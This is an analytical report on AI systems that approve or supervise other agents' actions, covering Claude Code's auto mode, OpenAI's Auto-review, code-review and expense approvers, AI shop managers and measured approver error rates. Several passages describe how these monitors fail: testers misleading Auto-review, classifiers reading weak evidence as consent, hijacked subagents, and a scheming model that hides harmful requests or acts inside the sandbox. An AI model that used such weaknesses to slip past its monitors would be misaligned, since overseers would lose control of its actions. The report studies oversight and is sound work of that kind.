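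Auto mode also checks work that one agent delegates to another. Claude Code can give part of a task to a subagent, which receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be. A classifier given only the subagent's conversation would treat the whole task as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task as the main agent hands it over, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. The first check can stop the handover, but the second only adds a warning.

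One limit on the classifier's authority, listed by Anthropic in August 2026, is that it should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The ban still depends on the classifier recognising that the data is leaving. Ordinary software enforces other limits. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's or company's deny rule applies in every mode, and auto mode does not automatically approve deletions that Claude Code recognises as aimed at critical folders.

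After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a screen where it can ask someone, it ends the process instead. When Codex reaches its limit, it ends only the agent's current turn.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had already chosen another default. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps within days, on the same plans. As of December 2026, Claude Code's documentation lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor, with no plan restrictions in recent versions. Users can still change modes during a session, and administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

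The new default also applies to people auto mode was not originally meant for, unless they switch back. When Anthropic first described the design, it said auto mode was for people who would otherwise skip all the checks, and was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic justifies the change by comparing auto mode with the average user. That is the right comparison for choosing a default, but it is little help to a team that reviews carefully.

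### Code changes and company expenses

Companies have given models the job of approving code changes as well as commands. Software teams commonly require a colleague to approve a proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that approvals from the company's AI reviewer could count towards this requirement. The feature is off by default, and administrators control it. If a developer adds new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, so it cannot cover code that Copilot has not reviewed.

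Anthropic's Claude Code team lets some code changes through without human approval, according to the company's account in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. A classifier rates the risk of each change. Low-risk changes such as documentation need no human approval once they pass automated reviews, ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. A second classifier can send a change to a person even when the first did not. A proponent of the strict view would object that a model decides which changes people see, although some kinds of change always go to a person. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. The team had also invested in other checks and faster repairs, so the figures do not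 isolate the effect of the approvals.

Assembled, a customer-support software company, has described its approver in more detail in *Code review bottlenecks*, by its co-founder and chief technology officer (Wang, 2026). After Assembled adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first human review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. The company first let software approve changes that affected only tests, but there were too few of these to make a difference.

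Assembled's next approver uses three agents. Codex and Claude Code review the change independently, and a third agent, which Assembled calls an orchestrator, combines their reviews, applies the company's policy and decides whether to approve. A fixed rule excludes changes of 1,000 lines or more. A model judges the other conditions. For example, the change must follow existing patterns in the code, come with evidence that it works, and not touch credentials, authentication, billing or permissions.

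Assembled began with a small group of testers, and the team that owned the policy checked every decision. The first policy was too strict. Wang argues that excessive strictness is easy to miss because engineers stop using the approver after two refusals. After the full launch, the approver accounted for 43% of merged changes over three weeks, with a median review time of eight minutes. Merged changes rose to 2.4 times their level before the company adopted agents. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed at 0.8%.

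Wang cautions that these results come from a rollout without a control group, and that bugs may take longer to appear. Engineers also adapted to the policy by splitting large changes into pieces that were more likely to qualify. This can make code easier to review, but it also lets a change too large for the approver reach it in parts.

Vendors have offered similar agents for company spending. PYMNTS's *Ramp Debuts AI Agents Designed for Company Controllers* (2025) reports a claim by Ramp, which makes expense software, that its agents review expenses, enforce a company's spending policy and block unauthorised purchases without waiting for the finance team. The article gives no error rate and no sum above which a person must decide. It shows that a vendor was marketing such agents by July 2025, but not that they had narrow limits or judged expenses well.

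The table lists each approver's authority as its developer describes it. The descriptions from Assembled and Ramp have not been independently checked.

| Approver | What it may do | What it may not do | Who sets its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Approve single actions outside the sandbox | Approve Computer Use of an application or requests for additional permissions | OpenAI writes the default; companies and users can change it, and the company's version prevails |
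| Auto mode | Approve shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Approve sending secrets to outsiders or anything a deny rule covers | Anthropic writes a fixed part; users and administrators add trusted systems, blocks and exceptions |
| Assembled's approver | Approve code changes under 1,000 lines that meet the policy | Approve longer changes or ones that touch credentials, authentication, billing or permissions | An internal team at Assembled |
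| Ramp's agents | Review expenses and block spending that breaks the policy | Not stated | The customer company, though Ramp says the agents also improve its guidelines |

In all four cases, people write the initial policy. Some keep firmer control of it afterwards than others. Assembled, for example, plans to feed recurring failures back into its policy automatically.

### Approval without guarantees

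Supporters of the strict view can object that an approver that only usually refuses dangerous actions is not a security control. The developers largely concede this. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing those cases, but Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

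An update can also make an approver worse. On 13 July 2026 OpenAI reversed a prompt change that had degraded Auto-review's reviewer, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). Updates can make a fixed-rule gate worse too, but a company can run the new version on last month's requests and see exactly which decisions change, whereas a model's answers may vary from one run to the next.

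Auto-review also examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot took place. Similarly, if a purchasing agent leaked confidential plans while searching a supplier's catalogue, the supervisory agent would have no request to refuse.

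One reply is that the guarantees should come from the fixed rules around the model. This works well for purchases, because the supervisory agent cannot approve an order that exceeds its limits, however bad its judgment. It works less well for Auto-review, because the reviewer's approval lets a command leave the sandbox. Assembled's 1,000-line limit is somewhere in between, because software can enforce it exactly but a short change can still do great harm.

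The other reply is that human review was already imperfect. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger thezvi considers auto mode not entirely safe but much safer than skipping permissions, and notes that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking. That is a good reason to give such users an AI approver, but a poor one for removing people from the few decisions they still make carefully. Anthropic's advice about live systems makes roughly the same distinction.

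Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI call Auto-review, their narrow approver, a compromise rather than the final design. They want agents that people can eventually trust with the same permissions as employees. They place this in the "far future", but add in a footnote that this may mean as soon as late 2026.

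## The case for giving AI supervisors a manager's wider powers

The third group thinks a supervisor that can only approve or refuse is too weak. Suppose two purchasing agents watch the same storeroom, so both order toner. The supervisory agent can refuse the second order, but it will have to refuse another one next month. A human office manager would tell one of the agents to stop watching that storeroom, but in the purchasing example only the finance controller can do that.

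The supervisory agent is well placed to notice the fault because it reads the small requests that the controller never sees. It could send her a suggestion, but if she takes a week to read it, the duplicates continue for a week. The company delegated small approvals to save her time, but now she has to review suggestions about procedure instead. Supporters of wider powers would let the supervisor assign work, adjust procedures, and create or stop agents.

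This argument is stronger the more often procedures need to change. Waiting for the controller does little harm in an office that revises its supply rules twice a year, but it does much more in a company with hundreds of agents, where suppliers and software change every week.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

Economists have studied the same choice in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and their goals are similar, she does better to accept his proposal, which gives him real authority.

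Suppose the controller approves every procedure change the supervisor suggests because she doesn't have time to study them. The supervisor already largely makes the rules, so giving it formal power to change procedures would make less difference than it seems. But the controller would lose the ability to step in when she knew better.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project, such as a better way to buy supplies. Each puts effort into finding out what the possible projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The best project for the company is worth *B* to the company. The subordinate's favourite, which might help his career or save him work, is worth *αB* to the company, where *α* is at most 1 and measures how well his interests match the company's.

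If the superior keeps the right to decide, the company's expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort.

She picks the best project if she has found it, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal if he has one. If she delegates the decision, the expected gain is

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − the cost of her effort.

He now picks his favourite whenever he has found it, and takes her suggestion only when he has found nothing.

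A superior who keeps the decision has more control, but her subordinate shows less initiative. The more often he expects her to overrule him, the less he gains from doing the research. Delegating the decision encourages him to do more research, but the company more often gets the option he prefers instead of the one it prefers.

For example, take a controller and a human purchasing manager, with a best project worth $10,000. Suppose her effort costs $10,000 × *E*². If *b* is the value of his favourite to him, suppose her choice is worth half of *b* to him on average and his effort costs 0.625*b* × *e*². Each chooses the effort that pays best given the other's choice:

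| Value of his favourite to the company | Who decides | Chance he finds out | Chance she finds out | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | Controller | 57% | 29% | $5,102 |
| $7,500 | Purchasing manager | 75% | 12.5% | $5,781 |
| $2,500 | Controller | 44% | 44% | $3,086 |
| $2,500 | Purchasing manager | 75% | 12.5% | $2,031 |

With these invented costs, delegation leaves the company better off than the other arrangement if his favourite is worth $7,500 to it, worse off at $2,500, and equally well off at $5,000.

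Aghion and Tirole's model also predicts that a superior will delegate decisions that matter little to her or on which she can trust the subordinate. They observe that companies often leave purchasing and short-term investment to their divisions but keep control of decisions that affect the rest of the firm, such as advertising and bargaining with unions. By this reasoning, an AI supervisor might decide how often to check the storeroom but not which payment rules the whole company follows.

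### Where the model fits software badly

A purchasing manager who expects to be overruled has less reason to do his research, but an AI supervisor will probably do as much research as its instructions and computing budget allow, regardless of who makes the final decision. Training could make the AI behave more like the manager, for instance by rewarding only proposals that people accepted, but a company need not train it that way.

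This difference removes the model's main reason to delegate. Suppose the subordinate is an AI agent that finds its favourite project 75% of the time, whether or not the controller delegates the decision. If that project is worth $7,500 to the company, the expected gain is $6,104 when she keeps the decision and $5,781 when she delegates it. Whatever the numbers, if both sides put in the same effort, keeping the decision is worth *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B* more. This amount is never negative, because the controller can accept the agent's proposal when she knows nothing better and overrule it when she does.

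The argument about delay still holds, because the basic model assumes that the superior can accept a proposal at once, whereas a real controller may be in a meeting or asleep. Aghion and Tirole extend the model so that investigating a proposal takes time in which the project could be earning money. The more urgent the decision, the more likely the superior is to accept the proposal with little or no checking. An urgent procedure change may therefore get either a late answer or a careless one. The company could address this by giving the supervisor more power, or by appointing a second person to answer when the controller is away.

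A superior overloaded with subordinates knows less about each one's work, but Aghion and Tirole find that some overload can be worthwhile because it leaves subordinates room for initiative. Overload has no such benefit if the subordinates are AI agents whose effort does not depend on how closely the superior watches them.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's preferred project never harms the company. They acknowledge that full delegation can be a mistake if the subordinate could impose very bad decisions. An AI supervisor deceived by an attacker, for example, might choose a supplier that takes the money and sends nothing. They also contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. In those cases, closer monitoring improves behaviour without reducing initiative. For an AI agent, raising its own spending limit is closer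 to embezzlement than to searching for a better project.

### Lead agents and agents that vote on rules

Some systems already give an agent one of a manager's powers, the power to direct others' work. Databricks' Supervisor Agent, for example, delegates tasks to other agents but has no power to make rules. People choose those agents, write the supervisor's instructions and set the permissions. The supervisor cannot use an agent on behalf of someone who lacks access to that agent.

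Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose letting agents make some of the rules. Their design is for agents that belong to different people and work together over the internet, where no single company can set the rules for everyone. Agents write the rules for particular tasks, ordinary software enforces them, and people judge disputes and impose penalties. Every agent is tied to a human owner, who can lose money if the agent misbehaves.

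The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read. At least five agents must sponsor a proposal, for instance to split a large job into smaller ones with separate budgets. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds and then rank all the options. The vote counts only if at least 60% take part, and the winner is the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. Software then checks that the plan stays within budget, that agents with the required skills exist, that the plan respects the division of powers and that its steps fit together. Another agent fills in a standard contract, and a final check compares it with what the agents approved.

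People set the rules that matter most for control: the basic contracts, the procedures for voting, enforcement and penalties, and the formula for agents' reputations. Within those limits, agents decide on budgets, deadlines and quality standards, but they cannot change how the system evaluates them. Ruan and Zhang concede that the agents govern their tasks but not their institutions.

In the purchasing example, the agents might vote on how to divide an office refit among themselves, while the controller set the total budget and the voting rules. No agent would have a manager's full powers, so AgentCity supports only part of the third group's case. The claim that the software makes unconstitutional rules impossible also goes beyond what its four tests check, since a plan to buy the wrong desks could pass them all.

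The April 2026 version of the paper reports no main results. The planned experiment has 200 agents share a pool of resources and compares four arrangements, from no governance to the full system. Pilots with five agents showed only that the set-up could run. Ruan and Zhang cite research in which people followed rules better when they had made them. Their main compliance test compares rules enforced by contracts with rules written in agents' prompts, so better compliance could come from the enforcement rather than from agents helping to write the rules.

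### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a research start-up, has put AI managers in charge of real businesses. It earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a vending-machine business that was later given an AI chief executive. In Andon's newer shops and cafés, according to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO" over other agents that handle procurement, customers and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

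The best-documented case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in spring 2026 under an AI manager called Luna. According to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, Luna received $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease, and was told to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a page from the shop written in the AI manager's voice, also lists access to the bank account, sales data and phone system.

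Luna could make rules for the staff but did not apply them consistently. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon's researchers eventually told Luna to look up its policies and assess the employee. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the researchers asked it to think more carefully about whether the employee suited the job. People reviewed that recommendation and carried it out.

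Luna therefore had less real authority than its title suggests. People decided when to raise the matter, and their second question may have steered the answer. Andon Labs says Luna still needs human oversight and can make mistakes that need correcting, according to IBTimes UK. The company is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay. However, in remarks quoted by Blooloop, it predicts that people will eventually be unable to stay in the loop.

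The shop has not made a profit, and its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. Andon's chief executive blames lenient management and weak business intuition, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The balance alone is poor evidence for that explanation, since new shops often lose money at first, some of the cash presumably went on stock and furniture, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The attendance policy is more informative, because Luna had the power to repair a bad process but for months did not notice it was failing.

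### When a rule is wrong

A mistaken rule usually does more damage than a mistaken approval. If the supervisory agent wrongly approves a $400 order, the company loses at most $400. If it wrongly adds a fraudulent supplier to the permitted list, every purchasing agent can order from that supplier until somebody notices. With a daily cap of $5,000, the company could lose $50,000 in ten working days, and more if the supervisory agent can also raise the cap.

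Mistaken instructions spread in a similar way. A supervisor that misunderstands a stock report might tell every purchasing agent to order paper, and each order could look reasonable at approval. If the same supervisor approves the orders, its misunderstanding affects both the instructions and the approvals.

Supporters can answer that corrections spread as far as mistakes do. An instruction that stops two agents from watching the same storeroom prevents every later duplicate order, whereas refusing an order prevents only that one. But a useful correction to the toner orders might save a few hundred dollars a year, while a bad change to the supplier list could cost far more in a week. So the case for wider powers is stronger for changes that the company can easily reverse and that could cost it little at worst.

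### Extending authority in stages

The supervisory agent could receive wider powers in stages. It could begin by suggesting changes that the controller must approve. If its suggestions proved good, it could make temporary changes that only tighten the rules, such as suspending a supplier for a day. Later it might change ordering procedures without asking, as long as the controller could undo the changes. It would assign tasks to other agents or create new ones only after that, and attenuation would keep their permissions within its own.

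Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement like the one for ordering procedures, which they call "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior may reverse the decision afterwards at some cost. If undoing a new procedure costs $2,000, the controller would leave one that wastes $500 and undo one that would waste $9,000. This removes the wait for approval while protecting the company from large, continuing losses. It does not recover money already lost, so it suits a change to the storeroom schedule better than a change to the supplier list.

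OpenAI's long-term aim of giving agents the same permissions as employees fits this gradual approach. Trębacz and colleagues add, "We do not live in that future today", and say that the agents themselves will need common sense and the ability to withstand attacks. Those permissions would still fall short of a manager's powers, because most employees cannot change their own spending limits or hire their own staff.

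OpenAI introduced its AI approver for coding agents in steps. It ran safety tests, used the approver internally, and cited its growing use there as a reason for confidence in a wider release. Assembled likewise started with a few testers. Both companies gave their approvers more users, but the job was still to approve or refuse, so their experience doesn't show whether an agent that approves well can safely make rules or direct others. AgentCity's planned experiment adds parts of the system with each new arrangement, but it does not give agents more authority as they earn it.

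A good record also takes a long time to build when the decisions are rare. Suppose the controller finds nothing wrong with the supervisor's first 100 suggestions. If the suggestions are independent and similar to later ones, the true rate of bad suggestions could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 suggestions without a mistake, or nearly three years at two a week. In that time the company would probably replace the underlying model more than once, and the old model's record would be weaker evidence about the new one.

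## How well AI approvers judge requests

A supervisory agent that rules on 200 requests a day builds a record much faster than one that suggests two rule changes a week. The record is useful only if somebody calculates the false approval rate (the share of bad requests the agent approved) and the false refusal rate (the share of good requests it refused).

The overall approval rate measures neither. Suppose the purchasing agents file 1,000 requests, ten of them bad. A perfect approver would approve 990. An approver that refused ten requests at random would also approve 990, but would usually let all ten bad ones through. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval, according to Anthropic, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a user may reject a plan because she would rather do the job another way, so plan rejections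 are weak evidence of how carefully users check commands.

AI approvers that miss fewer dangerous actions usually block more harmless ones. In Anthropic's own tests of auto mode, the classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With a slower second stage added, the classifier missed 17% and wrongly blocked 0.4%. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would stop about one more of them than the two stages together, but it would also block about 800 more harmless actions. Those extra refusals aren't justified for toner orders, but they might be for commands that can delete a customer database.

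### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing people with auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, where they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it didn't run anything harmful.

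The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked six. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands. If their errors had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 100 (910 × 116 / 1,053). The actual overlap is slightly larger, probably because some commands were harder to recognise as dangerous.

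A second check helps only when it catches something the first check missed. If a tester had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, she would have stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, raising the total stopped from 937 to 943. If her errors had been independent of auto mode's, she would have stopped about 16. If auto mode had instead reviewed everything that testers approved, it would have stopped 800 of the 910 dangerous commands they missed. The testers added little mainly because they caught few dangerous commands overall, so a more attentive reviewer could add much more.

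The study also measured approval fatigue, the loss of attention as prompts accumulate. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Even early in the session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main reason for their poor result. They had nothing of their own at stake, and the prompt showed them a command without its consequences. The comparison also omits false refusals, so an approver that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

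### What people see before they decide

People approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers ruled on requests from an agent that handled email, documents and procurement. Half of the requests were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The rate was lowest (24.2%) when the screen also stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices the user had said not to send.

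The gain from that last sentence could be due to chance, but the effect of the extra information was larger. With the fullest screen, volunteers approved 85.8% of good requests, down from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt, and their median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. The volunteers were unusually well placed to catch mistakes, because each made only 12 decisions and had reason to be suspicious when half the requests were bad.

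In the purchasing example, the finance controller may approve "toner, $320" without much thought. She would be more likely to stop if the screen showed that this was the third toner order in a month for an office with one printer.

Fatigue and poor information also cause problems outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the command. Some reports belong to both groups. Incident reports can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

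A supervisory agent that escalates too readily can therefore make the controller's judgement worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. The simulation assumes this decline and does not measure it in people. But if the controller does tire this way, sending her every doubtful toner order leaves her less able to catch a fraudulent $8,000 furniture order.

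### The developers' own figures

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

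These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 400 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 10 auto mode sessions per 100,000 would be seriously harmful, which would reverse the result. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

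Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from a smaller but more relevant set of 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as the user's consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a code change, the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the change's history. A supervisory agent would make the same kind of mistake if an office manager remarked that toner was running low and the agent treated this as approval for 80 cartridges.

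At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. Some of the refusals may have been correct, since users also approve bad commands. In artificial cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible changes, it wrongly approved 9.7%.

If that rate also held for the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, and all seven refusals there were correct, the reviewer would have missed less than one bad request on average. The actual number could be higher, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

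Both developers tested their own products, and each chose the cases and decided what counted as dangerous.

### Tests by other researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode a much harder test, using 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open exactly what the agent could change or how much damage it might do. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. One reason is that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

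The classifier did little better on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so in these cases a block was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe. Ji and colleagues point out that their requests differ from ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more context.

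Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results apply more to the design than to Anthropic's product. Across 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% when no approval was required. They also tested 102 tasks in which the harm came from a program started by the command and couldn't be seen in the command itself. On these tasks, auto mode reduced the rate of harm only from 71.6% to 62.7%.

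Each of the 102 tasks had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless program. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins. No approver that reads only the request and the command can tell a dangerous task from its twin. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approver what changed. With that evidence, the approver blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins. Without it, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the twins. Wu and colleagues were testing their own system and ran each task only once, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

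Using a newer model does not solve the problem by itself. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review model-written code, half of which was correct. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. These reviewers, too, might have done better with more information.

Models can judge requests very well when they have a clear policy and all the relevant facts. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave models 1,215 requests based on public examples of access-control rules. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly refused ten of the 767 permitted ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests. However, ordinary software produced the test's correct answers by applying the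 rules directly, so a company could leave such decisions to a policy gate.

A statistic called Youden's *J* combines the two error rates:

*J* = share of bad requests refused + share of good requests approved − 1.

A perfect approver scores 1, and an approver that refuses good and bad requests equally often scores 0. None of the ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions* scored above 0.15. The other tests give these values:

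| Approver and test | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions (Anthropic) | 83% | 99.6% | 0.83 |
| Auto-review, artificial bad requests and real good ones (Trębacz and colleagues) | 90.3% | 99.1% | 0.89 |
| Auto mode's classifier, vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 29.7% | 68.1% | −0.02 |
| Caper, twin tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 84.3% | 99.0% | 0.83 |
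| Qwen3.5-27B, access-control rules (Jing and colleagues) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 0.98 |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 |
| Volunteers shown the consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | 85.8% | 0.62 |

The rows can't be used to rank the approvers, because the tests differ in difficulty. In the two developers' rows, the good and bad requests also come from different collections, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than twins. The two results for auto mode show how much the measured performance depends on the choice of cases.

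Adversarial tests, including some that Anthropic commissioned from outside firms, have also misled approvers of this kind into allowing harmful actions.

### The supervisor in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI approver in a real business. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and gave customers too many discounts and free items. Anthropic and Andon Labs then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

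After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. That percentage alone doesn't show bad judgement, since the requests might have been reasonable. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, which is better evidence of poor judgement, because Anthropic counts a refund or credit as giving up the full price, while a discount gives up only part of it. Much of the leniency may have moved from discounts to refunds and credits.

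The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive. The company had also upgraded the models and given Claudius better tools, and it had no similar shop without a chief executive for comparison. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which gives some support for improving the rules rather than adding an approver.

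Anthropic attributes many of the failures Cash and Claudius shared to the model they both ran on. For example, both were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. That case is weak evidence for this explanation, since many human managers would have missed the law too. Anthropic does not report trying a different model as chief executive. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made both agents too generous, and a model from another company might have had similar training.

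### When models make the same mistakes

If two approvers each miss 10% of bad requests and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. For two approvers with the same false approval rate *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second approver removes less than half of the false approvals instead of nine-tenths.

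*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would have produced 33%. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A company that replaces both its purchasing agents and their supervisor with better models may therefore get fewer mistakes overall, but the agents and supervisor will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

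Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but too many of the others were wrong on the same questions for the vote to match the best model.

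These studies measured answers to questions, so their figures don't apply directly to approvals. An approver has only two main choices, so two approvers that both misjudge a bad request must give the same wrong answer. A company needs to know how often both fail on the same request, as in the comparison of 110 with 100 for the testers and auto mode.

Using the same model to do and review work creates further problems. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer when the prompt presents it as their own. In one setting, this made approval of an unsafe code change five times as likely. A company can reduce this risk by presenting the request neutrally to the supervisor in a new conversation. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer but rejected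 35% of the correct answers. Only a reviewer from another model family significantly improved accuracy, although it caught fewer errors.

Whether a different model is worth adding depends on the model it joins. Jing and colleagues calculated what would happen if two models both had to approve a request. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the smaller Qwen model removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and lost eight correct ones. Adding OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed its only wrong approval but refused 171 permitted requests. In the purchasing example, the second pair would send many good orders to the controller to stop one bad one.

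Giving an AI approver independent evidence may help more than using a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a test in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while reviewers with independent sources approved 22.9%. A supervisory agent that reads only a purchasing agent's request will accept a false claim that the storeroom is empty unless the claim looks odd. If it can also read the storeroom's stock count, it could find the mistake even if both agents run on the same model.

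### A trial that would settle the question

None of these tests compares an AI approver with attentive people on the same good and bad requests. A purchasing trial could make that comparison with four kinds of approver: a controller with a light workload and full information, a controller with her usual workload, a supervisory agent that runs on the same model as the purchasing agents, and one that runs on another developer's model. An independent organisation should run the trial and publish its measures and thresholds in advance.

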